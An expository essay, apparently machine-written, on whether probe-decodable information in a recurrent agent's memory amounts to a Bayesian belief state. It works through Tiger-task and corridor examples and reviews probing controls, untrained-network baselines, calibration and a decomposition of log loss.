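# Whether decodable hidden-state information in an agent amounts to a belief state

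## Hidden variables, agent memory and the Bayes filter

In the theory of decisions under uncertainty, a belief state is a probability distribution over whatever an agent cannot observe directly, such as its own position in a building or the card another player holds. Bayes' rule specifies how that distribution should change with each new observation. Most neural-network agents have no such distribution built in. They carry a vector of activations from one time step to the next, and training shapes what it contains. Researchers can train a smaller model, called a probe, to predict the agent's position from that vector. Even if the probe predicts the position correctly, it is a further question whether the agent believes it is there.

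In *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*, Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) trained agents that saw a 3D maze in first person and earned reward for reaching a goal. No part of the training objective scored position directly. A linear classifier nevertheless learned to identify the agent's cell in the maze from the activations of its memory, choosing among 50 cells in the small mazes and 135 in the large ones. The classifier gives a probability for every cell, so its output looks like a belief. But it learned from the true positions, which the agent never received, and the probabilities are primarily the classifier's own. Whether they are also the agent's depends on the definition of a belief, which predates these networks.

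### Partially observable tasks and beliefs

The usual model of such a problem is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought it from operations research to AI planning. The environment has a state s that the agent cannot see. When the agent takes an action a, the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a), which does not depend on earlier states or actions. The agent then receives a reward and an observation o, which has probability O(o | s′, a). The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over time, usually with later rewards discounted.

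An agent that reacts only to its latest observation must do the same thing in every place that looks the same. To do better, it has to use its history, everything it has observed and done so far in the episode. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, write the history as η and define a policy as a mapping from histories to actions. Histories keep growing during an episode. The belief, or posterior, condenses a history into an object of fixed shape, b(s) = p(s | η), which gives one probability for each possible state.

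Kaelbling and colleagues consider having an agent keep track of only its most likely state. They reject this because a lost agent should sometimes read a map or ask for directions, and it can only tell that it is lost if it keeps track of its uncertainty. They describe an office robot that is almost sure it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, with a small chance that it is on the fifth. Recording only "fourth floor" would leave out most of the robot's information. An average with an error bar would be no better, because it would place the robot around the fifth or sixth floor, where it almost certainly isn't.

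### How the Bayes filter works

The Bayes filter computes the new belief from the old belief, the last action and the new observation:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum is the prediction step. For each state the agent might have been in, it multiplies the probability of that state by the probability that the action leads from there to s′, then adds the results. This gives the probability of s′ before the new observation. The factor in front is the correction step. It multiplies the predicted probability of each state by the probability of getting the observation in that state, so states that fit the observation better become more probable relative to the others. The divisor is the overall probability of the observation and only makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

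A four-cell corridor example from Kaelbling and colleagues shows both steps. Cell 3 is the goal, which the agent recognises on arrival; the other cells look identical. The agent is equally likely to start in any of those three, and it tries to move east. It succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves west, but if it would hit an end wall, it stays where it is. After the move, it does not observe the goal.

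| Belief | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 (goal) | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| After prediction | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| After correction | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |

The prediction step gives the goal a probability of one third. Seeing no goal reduces that to zero, and the filter rescales the other probabilities to sum to one. After a second move east, again with no goal in sight, the posterior is 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, work through a version of the same corridor in which moves never fail, and two moves east without finding the goal leave the agent certain that it is in the last cell. The posteriors differ even though the actions and observations are the same, because the filter uses the transition and observation probabilities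 as well as the history. A claim that some memory holds the posterior therefore has to specify a model of the task. The usual standard is an ideal observer, which computes the exact posterior from the true model.

The filter doesn't need the old history, because earlier observations add nothing about the present state once the current belief is known. This is also why the belief suffices for choosing actions. The filter does need T and O, which an agent that learns from experience doesn't have at the start. Even when both are known, the sum becomes intractable if there are very many states or a continuum of them. In that case, Lambrechts and colleagues use a particle filter, which approximates the belief with a set of sampled states.

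### Recurrent memory and the probe

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one step at a time. Its memory state h is the vector of activations that it carries forward. Lambrechts and colleagues set its update next to that of the belief:

bₜ = f(bₜ₋₁; aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

hₜ = u(hₜ₋₁; aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Here f is the Bayes filter and u is the network's update function. Both take the previous summary, the last action and the new observation, and return a new summary. Even a network with random weights has this form, so although the match makes it natural to suspect that training pushes u towards f, it doesn't show that this happens. The task's probabilities determine f completely, whereas u depends on how the network was trained. Each entry of b also has a labelled meaning, such as the probability of cell 4, but no single activation in h has to stand for anything. If h does contain the posterior, it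 may be spread over hundreds of activations in a code that nobody designed.

Some memories can be read without a probe. In *Grid or Nodes?*, McMillen and Yilmaz (2026) contrast two ways of remembering moving objects that have left a camera's view. One is a Kalman filter, the form the Bayes filter takes for linear motion with normally distributed noise. It stores each object's position and velocity along with their uncertainties. The other is a learned grid of features, which never stores a position as a number, so reading one from it requires a probe.

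*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the general method, which is to record a trained model's internal representations on many inputs and train a separate classifier, or probe, to predict some property from them. For an agent in a maze, the representation is the memory h and the property might be the agent's true position, which is available from the simulator but not given to the agent. The agent's weights stay frozen throughout; as Mirowski and colleagues put it, their decoder "can only see the representation exposed by the model, not change it". The probe's accuracy depends on both the memory and the probe, and Belinkov stresses that accuracy doesn't show whether the agent uses the information.

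Whether a variable is hidden also depends on what the agent receives. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that have no vision but receive their current location relative to their starting point in every input. Their current position is therefore not hidden, but walls and collisions are, since the agents also lack a collision sensor. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model receives the whole grid as text at every step, including its own position. The paper uses "belief" for the distribution that a probe reads from the model's activations, which is a legitimate but different use of the word. An ideal observer with the same input would be certain of the position, so any spread in the probe's distribution must come from something other than missing evidence.

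### The Tiger task

The Tiger task has only two states, so it can be worked through by hand, unlike a maze. It is still enough to distinguish most of the things people mean by "belief". A tiger is behind one of two doors, with equal probability, and a reward is behind the other. The agent can open either door or listen. Opening the tiger's door scores −100, and opening the other scores +10. Listening scores −1 and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. Once the agent opens a door, the task places the tiger at random again.

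Listening doesn't move the tiger, so the prediction step changes nothing and only the correction matters. Suppose the agent hears the tiger on the left. The probability that it is on the left becomes

0.5 × 0.85 ÷ (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.15) = 0.85.

A second hearing on the left raises the belief to 0.85² ÷ (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97. If the second hearing is on the right instead, the two cancel and the belief returns to 0.5.

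The arithmetic is simpler in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the tiger is on the left. Hearing the tiger on the left adds ln(0.85/0.15), about 1.73, to the log odds, and hearing it on the right subtracts the same amount. Opening the right-hand door has an expected immediate reward of 10p − 100(1 − p), or 110p − 100.

| Heard so far | Log odds of "left" | Belief in "left" | Expected reward for opening the right-hand door |
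|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
| Left | 1.73 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| Left, left | 3.47 | 0.97 | +6.7 |
| Left, right | 0 | 0.50 | −45 |

In both the second and third rows, the best guess is that the tiger is on the left, so the right-hand door is the better one to open. But opening it loses 6.5 on average in one case and gains 6.7 in the other. A memory that kept only the best guess would be the same in both cases. A probe that decoded only which side the tiger is on would also miss the difference, even if the memory held it.

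The belief alone doesn't determine how sure the agent should be before it opens a door. With one action left, opening beats listening once p exceeds 0.90, because the expected reward for opening, 110p − 100, is then greater than the −1 for listening. With two actions left, Kaelbling and colleagues show that the optimal policy starts by listening whatever the belief, since opening a door reshuffles the tiger and leaves the agent ignorant for its last move. For the discounted task with no fixed end, they derive a policy that listens until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. Cassandra and colleagues find that as the penalty for opening the tiger's door shrinks, the agent needs only a single hearing and then none. Given the same hearings, all of these agents should have the same belief but act on it differently.

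The two-hearing policy also needs very little memory. Kaelbling and colleagues draw it as a small graph whose nodes record only how far one side is ahead. The agent follows an arrow after each hearing and never computes a probability. This leaves open whether it has a belief, because the count gives a probability only when combined with the accuracy of the hearings. An observer who knows that hearings are 85% accurate can convert the count exactly, with a lead of one giving 0.85 and a lead of two giving 0.97. If hearings were only 65% accurate, a lead of two would give about 0.78, and an agent following the optimal graph would wait for a lead of five, which gives about 0.96.

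Counting also stops working if the tiger can move. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) includes a dynamic Tiger task of this kind. Suppose the tiger changes doors with probability 0.1 between hearings. After one hearing on the left, the belief that the tiger is there is 0.85, but the prediction step lowers it to 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.78 before the next hearing. A second hearing on the left raises it to about 0.95. A hearing on the right instead lowers it to about 0.38, because the tiger may have moved since the first hearing and the newer evidence therefore counts for more. A memory that only counts hearings would weight the two equally and wrongly give 0.5.

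"The agent has a belief state" can thus mean several things. A probe that names the right door or the right cell directly supports only the weakest claim, that a decoder can read a point estimate from memory. A stronger claim is that a decoder can read a calibrated posterior, so that the tiger is on the left in 85% of the cases where the readout is 0.85. A third is that the memory is sufficient for control, meaning that it keeps everything from the history that acting well requires; the counter does this in the original task, although it contains no probabilities. A fourth is that each new observation moves the memory from its code for the old posterior to its code for the one that Bayes' rule requires. Kuo and colleagues make this kind of distinction when they object that decoding measures only correlations, and ask instead for mappings between memory and belief under which both the transitions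 and the outputs agree. The last claim is that the agent acts on what the probe decodes, so that altering only that content in memory would change which door it opens.

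## What a successful probe does and does not show

In one maze, Mirowski and colleagues correctly decoded position 85.5% of the time for the agent whose position was easiest to decode. The same kind of probe was right only about 50% of the time for a simpler recurrent agent, and also for a feed-forward agent, which has no memory and responds only to the current frame. Although 50% is far better than guessing among dozens of cells, the feed-forward agent's score shows that this accuracy doesn't require memory, so the simpler recurrent agent's score is no evidence that it remembered anything about where it was. Even a claim to have decoded a point estimate therefore needs a baseline.

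### Decodability depends on the probe, the data and the loss

"Decodable" sounds like a property of the memory alone. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a definition that makes the missing terms explicit. Let Y be the hidden variable and X whatever the probe receives, such as the memory state. A family V contains all the probes under consideration, each of which turns X into a probability distribution over Y. Then

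H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log f[X](Y) that any probe f in V achieves

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

The log loss, −log f[X](Y), is large when the probe gives a low probability to the true value of Y. H_V(Y | ∅) is the loss of the best probe that ignores its input. The V-information, or usable information, is that loss minus the loss of the best probe given the memory. It is zero if the memory doesn't improve on the family's best predictions without it.

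V-information depends on which functions the family V contains. It equals Shannon's mutual information if V contains every possible function, and R² multiplied by the variance of Y if V contains only linear probes that output a normal distribution with fixed variance.

The average also depends on the episodes in the data. If every episode starts in the same corner, a probe can do well by estimating how much time has passed, and it will do worse once the starting points vary. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) similarly cautions that an average over a subset of cases is not the V-information of that subset, because the probe learned from a different distribution. The choice of loss also matters, since accuracy measures only whether the top guess is right.

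### The data-processing argument

A recurrent agent computes its memory h from its history η. By the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, no function of the history can have more mutual information with Y than the history has:

I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; η)

In the Tiger task, the agent starts with one bit of uncertainty about which side the tiger is on. Two hearings provide 0.60 bits of information on average. However the network processes them, its memory can hold at most 0.60 bits about the tiger's side, and a probe with unlimited capacity could extract all 0.60 from the raw hearings. The agent's weights add no information about the tiger's side because they are the same in every episode.

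Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) make this argument against the probing of language models in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. Their main example is BERT, a network that turns each word of a sentence into a vector that depends on the rest of the sentence. If every such vector is unique, someone could in principle reconstruct the sentence from it, so we know before training a probe that the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. They argue that researchers should use the strongest probe they can, since a weak one only underestimates the information. They also think it is a false dichotomy to ask whether the representation has the structure or the probe has merely learned the task.

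Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments show a problem with this view. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context, on labelling parts of speech in eleven languages. The estimated gain from context was positive in only five languages and negative in several others, though the theorem rules out a negative true gain. They attribute the negative estimates to the difficulty of learning the ideal probe from limited data. They conclude that researchers should find a rigorous definition of how easy information is to extract, but don't attempt one themselves.

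### Information for a limited reader

Xu and colleagues, writing shortly before Pimentel and colleagues, used an encrypted message to show why accessibility matters. In Shannon's sense, the message contains all the information in the plain text, because someone with unlimited computing power could decipher it, but a realistic reader could get almost nothing from it. Decryption adds no mutual information but creates a great deal of usable information. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) make the same point in *Conditional probing* with a code that gives every sentence its own arbitrary number. These numbers have as much mutual information with grammar as BERT's vectors do, but are plainly less useful.

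The Tiger task gives a small example of this. Suppose one agent's memory stores two hearings, and another's stores the first hearing and whether the second agreed with it. Each memory can be computed from the other, so both contain 0.60 bits of information about the tiger's location. A linear probe with a logistic output gets all 0.60 bits from the first agent's memory but only 0.39 from the second's, the same amount as from the first hearing alone. Agreement by itself favours neither door, and a weighted sum cannot express "trust the first hearing more if the second agreed". A layer that multiplied the two entries together would make the other 0.21 bits usable by the probe.

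This emphasis on accessibility seems right for the question of belief. The exact posterior is computed from the history and adds no information to it, so an argument that dismissed accessibility would also dismiss the Bayes filter. The filter puts the information in a form that is easy to act on. The layers that turn an agent's memory into an action are also limited in what they can extract, and they are often small. But a probe family only stands in for those layers. The choice of family is a hypothesis about how they might use the memory, and an intervention on the memory could test that hypothesis.

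Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how accessible information is by the effort needed to extract it, counted in bits. In their setup, a sender has the memory states and the correct labels, a receiver has only the memory states, and the sender must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. A probe can compress the labels, but the receiver needs the probe too, so the total includes the bits for the probe as well as those for correcting its errors. Their online code removes the need to send the probe. Both sides train the same probe on the labels sent so far, starting with 0.1% of the data, and use it to compress the next block. Labels that a probe can learn from a few examples therefore take fewer bits to send.

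Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo, a language model built from recurrent layers, and to a copy with random weights everywhere above the word embeddings. Probes for parts of speech had similar accuracy on the first recurrent layer of each, 97.8% for the trained model and 95.7% for the random one, but the labels took 192 kilobits to send with the trained layer and 294 with the random one.

### Controls for the probe's own capacity

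A probe with enough parameters can memorise labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, test for this by assigning each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stays the same wherever the word appears. Because the assignment is random, a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

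A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26 points. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the first probe's selectivity to 16.6 points and barely lowered its accuracy on the real task. Dropout, the most popular way of constraining probes at the time, didn't reliably raise selectivity.

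Accuracy can be a misleading measure of a probe's success. On ELMo's word embeddings, Voita and Titov's probe was more accurate on random labels (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). Encoding the random labels still took far more bits, 267 kilobits compared with 163 for the real ones.

For an agent, the counterpart of a word would be anything that lets a probe look up the answer, such as the current observation or the time step. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the control this way for language models. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will recover the answer when patched into the model. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore gives all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real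 labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes behind the main results scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average AUROC (the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one) of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

Pimentel and colleagues question why control tasks should penalise a probe for memorising, since memorising words is a large part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on random labels, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although a separate test had indicated the opposite. The paper attributes this to the words not being random, even though their labels are. A representation that identifies words clearly makes any label attached to them easy to learn, so the control score partly measures the representation as well as the probe. This makes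 a high score on random labels harder to interpret than a low one, which is still reassuring.

### The same probe on raw history

Even when a probe does well on that test, the variable may have been just as easy to decode from the agent's inputs. The direct check is to train the same kind of probe on the raw history, or as much of it as is practical, and compare the results. The data-processing argument assumes an unlimited probe on the history, but this comparison uses the same limited kind of probe on both, so it can decode the variable better from the hidden state than from the history.

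Subtracting the baseline's score can understate what a memory contributes, however. Hewitt and colleagues point out that a representation encoding only what the baseline lacks would score below the baseline, even though it adds information. Their conditional probing trains one probe on the baseline and the representation together and another on the baseline alone, padded with zeros, then takes the difference between their scores. In ELMo, ordinary subtraction put the first recurrent layer ahead of the second by 0.04 bits on coarse parts of speech, and conditioning on the word embeddings halved that gap. This method suits an agent whose policy receives the latest observation directly, because such an agent gains little from also storing it in memory.

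With a fixed tiger, the raw-history baseline is perfect. Write each hearing as +1 for left and −1 for right. The log odds that the tiger is on the left are then

L = 1.73 × (o₁ + o₂ + … + oₙ)

The log-odds of the posterior are a weighted sum of the hearings, so a linear probe with a logistic output recovers the exact posterior from the raw hearings. If the same kind of probe recovers it from an agent's memory, the memory has kept the hearings, or their sum, in a linear form. That doesn't show that the agent has learned any inference beyond counting.

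If the tiger may change doors with probability 0.1 between hearings, the prediction step changes the log odds to

L′ = ln[(0.9eᴸ + 0.1) ÷ (0.1eᴸ + 0.9)]

and only then does the next hearing add or subtract 1.73. This function flattens out as the belief becomes more certain. Near a belief of 0.5 it preserves about 80% of a small difference in log odds, but near 0.977, the highest belief that any run of left hearings can produce, it preserves only about 17%. How much an old hearing still counts thus depends on what the others were, whereas a linear probe has to give each hearing a fixed weight.

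The baseline no longer succeeds by construction, but it can still come close. Because the two doors are symmetrical, a linear probe on the raw hearings, with a separate weight for each, fits the log odds exactly for up to three hearings. With four, the fit is no longer exact, but the probe still reaches an R² of 0.995 if all sixteen possible sequences count equally. An R² of 0.99 from an agent's memory would be slightly worse than this baseline. A nonlinear task is therefore useful only if the baseline fails by a margin that the experiment can detect.

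### Untrained networks and the reservoir effect

Raw history is also a poor match for memory in one respect, because even a recurrent network with random weights mixes its inputs nonlinearly, and some of those mixtures will happen to suit the probe. The network also retains past inputs, since each new memory state depends on the last. This tendency of an untrained recurrent network to keep a decodable trace of its inputs is called the reservoir effect.

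Echo state networks use this effect. Their recurrent weights stay at fixed random values, and *Empirical Analysis of Limits for Memory Distance in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022) explains that training consists of a simple linear regression on the output weights. Fitting a linear probe to an untrained agent is almost exactly the same procedure. *Dynamics and Computational Principles of Echo State Networks* (2025) describes how the random dynamics preserve past inputs and map them into a form that a linear readout can separate.

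The standard measure is linear memory capacity. It sums, over all delays, the fraction of the variance in the input from that many steps ago that the best linear readout can recover. The total cannot exceed the number of units. According to *Contraction, Criticality, and Capacity* (2025), random sparse reservoirs reach about 0.6 of that limit, which would be roughly 300 for a network of 512 units. That figure is for a one-dimensional input, and an agent's observations usually have many dimensions that share the same capacity. An agent's untrained network also isn't designed as a reservoir and may forget sooner. Even so, a few dozen Tiger hearings would use little of the capacity, and a linear readout could add them up. Nonlinear units trade some of this linear memory for nonlinear functions of past inputs, which are the kind needed to track a moving tiger.

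The control is to run the same probe on an untrained network with the same architecture. But an untrained agent choosing its own actions would collect different observations, so Wijmans and colleagues moved one along the trained agent's path. They then gave a second navigating agent the untrained agent's memory, the trained agent's memory or an empty one. Because the trained and untrained agents followed the same path, any difference between their memories comes from the weights. Hennig and colleagues and Mikulik and colleagues also examined untrained networks when comparing recurrent agents with Bayesian ones.

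Skipping this control can lead to the wrong conclusion, as *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2026) shows. A GFlowNet is a network that learns to build varied, high-reward objects step by step. The paper's GFlowNet assembled molecules from purchasable ingredients, and its reward was a standard drug-likeness score. Linear probes on its internal vectors for 32,054 molecules decoded molecular size with an R² of 0.996 and drug-likeness with an R² of 0.59, and they detected halogens perfectly. The probes fell to chance on shuffled labels. From these results alone, it would have been easy to conclude that the network had learned some chemistry.

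The same probes did about as well on a randomly initialised copy of the network. They scored 0.581 for drug-likeness, against 0.586 on the trained network, and training improved the score by no more than 0.036 on any of the eleven properties. The probes were decoding information that the architecture and the description of the atoms supplied without training. Training had clearly changed the network, since only the trained version could generate good molecules, but these probes couldn't detect the change. The comparison used a single random initialisation, though the gaps are so small that another is unlikely to reverse the result.

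*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". The GFlowNet result doesn't quite contradict that, because the untrained network encodes the properties too, but it does show that a network can encode a property without having learned it. Shuffled labels are also a weaker test than Hewitt and Liang's control task, because the labels have no consistent link to anything in the input. Even a probe with a huge capacity to memorise would score at chance on new molecules.

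In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026) shows that the control can also come out in favour of training. A transformer read the digits of a number n in base 8 and had to write the next term T(n) of its Collatz sequence, which is n/2 if n is even and 3n + 1 if it is odd. Linear classifiers then tried to decode several features from the network's internal states:

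| What the classifier receives | Remainder of n after division by 16 | Leading digit of T(n) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw input digits | 1.000 | 0.607 |
| Untrained encoder | 1.000 | 0.852 |
| Trained encoder, step 2,000 | 1.000 | 0.939 |
| Trained encoder, step 160,000 | 1.000 | 0.995 |

The remainder depends only on the last two digits, so its perfect score is not evidence about the effect of training. The leading digit of the answer depends on several digits together. Most of the improvement over the raw input, from 0.607 to 0.852, comes from the random network, and a study with only a raw-input baseline would have credited all of it to learning. The rest comes from training, and it helps when a decoder has little data. With 1,000 training numbers, a new decoder reached 96% accuracy on the frozen trained encoder and 27% on a random one. With 50,000 numbers, the random encoder was good enough.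 Training had made the relevant features available from less data, which description length is meant to measure.

Neither of these networks had a hidden state to infer, since the molecule and the number were in the input. *Improving World Models Using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes* (Zahorodnii, 2025) comes closer to the agent case. A recurrent network received only distance readings from the game Flappy Bird and learned to predict the next ones. One version was also trained to make the bird's height, speed and angle linearly decodable. Other features of the game were easier to decode from that version than from an untrained network, but training on prediction alone gave no such improvement. The comparison shows four networks for each setting, so the evidence is suggestive rather than firm.

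The choice of baseline can also affect how large a result looks. Lam-Muir (2026), in *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, probed a model for answers it couldn't yet give. The probe was right 5.6% of the time, more than double the 2.5% for both chance and an untrained copy. But a baseline that used only answer frequencies was right 4.8% of the time. Lam-Muir reports all these figures side by side and calls the effect weak.

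Work on agents still moves quickly from decodability to stronger terms. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, study drones whose learned policy sometimes has to hand over control. They cite the finding of Lambrechts and colleagues that recurrent memory correlates with beliefs, and infer that such memory is a learned "information state". An information state is a summary that predicts reward and its own next value, and a correlation doesn't test for either. Their own probing is more careful. It compares memory with and without an interruption, and task variables are harder to decode after one. The architecture is the same in both cases, so it can't explain the drop. But the interruption also changes the flight path, and part of the drop may come from different observations.

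### What a probing claim should report

A claim that an agent's memory makes a hidden variable decodable should state:

- what the agent received as input, and whether the variable was really hidden from it;
- the probe family, its size and the amount of data it trained on;
- which episodes the score covers, and whether the test episodes use new mazes, starting points or paths;
- the log loss or description length as well as the accuracy, next to the score for guessing from frequencies alone;
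- the score on random labels tied to something that the probe could memorise;
- the score of the same probe on raw history, and what memory adds when the probe has both;
- the scores of several untrained networks with the same architecture, run on the same histories as the trained agent.

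## A best guess compared with a calibrated posterior

In the Tiger task, a probe that names the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time after two hearings is as accurate as the evidence allows. It would also score 85% on a memory that had lost the first hearing, because even an ideal observer can only guess when the two hearings disagree. Accuracy therefore can't show whether a memory holds the whole posterior or only part of it.

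### Three decoding targets

The most common target for a probe is the true state, such as the tiger's actual side or the agent's actual cell. A more demanding target is the ideal observer's full posterior, b(s) = p(s | η). Researchers can also try to decode a single measure of the posterior's spread, usually its entropy or variance. Entropy is the average of −log b(s) under the posterior. It is zero when one state is certain and 1 bit when two states are equally likely.

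*Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues, 2023) tries two of these targets on the same recurrent networks, fitting a linear map from memory to the exact belief and a classifier from memory to the true state.

With enough data and a flexible enough probe, training on the true state and training on the ideal posterior lead to the same function, p(s | h). This function is how often each state occurs when the memory is h, and it equals the average of the ideal posteriors at those moments. The result is the same because, given the history, the true state is a random draw from the ideal posterior, so scoring a probe on many draws gives the same average log loss as scoring it against the posterior itself. The posterior is a less noisy label, so a probe trained on it should need fewer episodes, but this requires being able to compute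 the posterior.

A probe can decode a summary of uncertainty from a memory that doesn't represent the hidden state itself. After two hearings, the posterior's entropy is 0.20 bits if they agree and 1 bit if they don't. A memory that recorded only whether they agreed would let a probe decode the entropy perfectly, but it would contain no information about where the tiger is. Entropy also ignores distance, as Walker, Pohl and colleagues (2022) point out in *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty*. If an observer is torn between two orientations of a line, the entropy is the same whether the two are nearly identical or far apart, but the standard deviation differs.

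### Calibration and sharpness

Calibration requires only that stated probabilities match actual frequencies. A probe that did not use the memory and always gave each door 50% would be perfectly calibrated, since the tiger is behind each door half the time, but its output would not help in choosing a door.

Weather forecasters have the same problem with climatology, the long-run average for a place and season. *Verifying probabilistic forecasts* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues) therefore also calls for sharpness, which it defines as prediction intervals that are narrower, on average, than those of a naive method such as climatology. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) describes the goal as "maximizing the sharpness of the predictive distributions subject to calibration". For a calibrated probe, the average log loss equals the average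 entropy of its outputs, so a lower log loss means a sharper probe.

Many calibrated forecasts lie between the base rate and the true posterior. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that assigns everyone in a group a 60% risk of cancer. If 60% of them have cancer, the classifier is calibrated, even if everyone in one subgroup has cancer and only 20% of the other subgroup do. The paper calls the resulting error the grouping loss, because the classifier has grouped cases that have different true probabilities. It also finds that the literature often confuses calibrated scores with true posteriors, although *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) credits the distinction to Murphy and Winkler in 1977.

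When there are many possible states, it also matters which probabilities the researcher checks. Machine-learning papers often test only top-label calibration, which for an agent in a maze would mean that the agent is in the most probable cell as often as that cell's probability implies. Perez-Lebel and colleagues warn that this doesn't show whether the smaller probabilities are calibrated. When the agent is lost, those smaller probabilities cover the other cells it might be in.

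### What a probe learns from true states

When a flexible probe is trained on true states with log loss, the loss is lowest if the probe outputs p(s | h), the frequency of each hidden state s when the memory is in state h. This output is calibrated by construction, because it still matches the frequencies of the hidden states when we pool all the memory states that produce the same output.

This argument holds however the agent works. If the memory contains nothing relevant, the probe outputs the base rate. An overconfident agent might act as though a single hearing made the tiger's side nearly certain, but the probe would still output 0.85, because it was trained on the true outcomes and a single hearing is right 85% of the time.

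The probabilities depend on the probe's training data as well as on the memory. If an agent only counts how far one side is ahead, a probe trained where hearings are 85% accurate will give a different probability for the same lead than one trained where they are 65% accurate. Both probes are calibrated, but the agent is the same.

Spread in a probe's output is ambiguous for the same reason. The agent's history may not determine the hidden state, or it may determine it but the memory has lost that information. In *Neural Predictive Belief Representations*, Guo, Azar and colleagues (2018) appear to give examples of both. They trained recurrent networks to predict future observations in simulated 3D environments, then trained a classifier to predict the agent's true position from the memory. In one environment, the agent started in one of two parallel hallways that it could tell apart only near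 the exit. The classifier divided its probability between the two hallways, as an ideal observer would.

Another environment was an almost symmetrical room, where only a faint pulse of light moving along the walls distinguished the two sides. Here too, the classifier assigned probability to mirror-image positions. But an observer who made full use of the pulses could have told these positions apart, so at least some of the spread probably came from the memory or the classifier. Guo and colleagues conclude that their representations encode the agent's uncertainty. Without an exact posterior for comparison, however, they could not distinguish spread introduced by the memory or classifier from uncertainty that the observations left unresolved.

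The test is whether p(s | h) equals p(s | η). If it does, someone who has only the memory should assign every state the same probability as someone who has the whole history.

### Splitting the log loss

Log loss can measure how far a memory falls short of this. Let q(s | h) be the probability that the probe gives to state s. Its average loss is

E[−log q(s | h)] = H(s | h) + E[KL(p(s | h) ‖ q(s | h))]

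H(s | h) is the average uncertainty about the state given the memory, which is the lowest loss any probe could reach. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss from using the probabilities q when the true ones are p. It is zero only when q equals p.

The next step compares the memory with the history. Since the agent computes its memory from the history, having both is no better than having the history alone. This gives

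H(s | h) = H(s | η) + I(s; η | h)

The conditional mutual information, I(s; η | h), is how much the full history would still reveal about the state to someone who already had the memory. H(s | η) is the ideal observer's own log loss. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

probe's log loss − ideal observer's log loss = I(s; η | h) + E[KL(p(s | h) ‖ q(s | h))]

The probe's excess loss is therefore the information the memory lost plus the probe's fitting error. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) derives a general form of this result that holds for any proper score. A score is proper if a forecaster cannot improve it on average by reporting something other than the true probabilities.

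We can calculate every term for the Tiger task. Given only the last hearing, the posterior is 0.85 and its entropy is 0.61 bits. Given both hearings, the entropy is 0.20 bits if they agree (a 74.5% chance) and 1 bit if they conflict (a 25.5% chance), so the average is 0.40 bits.

| What the memory keeps | Best-guess accuracy | Log loss of the best probe (bits) | Excess over the ideal observer (bits) |
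|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Whether the two hearings agreed | 50% | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| The last hearing | 85% | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| Both hearings | 85% | 0.40 | 0 |

All four probes are calibrated. Like the cancer classifier, the probe on the last hearing gives the same probability to cases with different true posteriors. In about three quarters of the cases to which it gives 0.85, the first hearing agreed and the true posterior is 0.97; in the rest it is 0.50. This difference affects the reward the agent can get. With one action left, an agent that remembers only the last hearing should listen again, for a reward of −1. An agent that remembers both can open a door whenever they agree, which raises its average reward to about +4.7.

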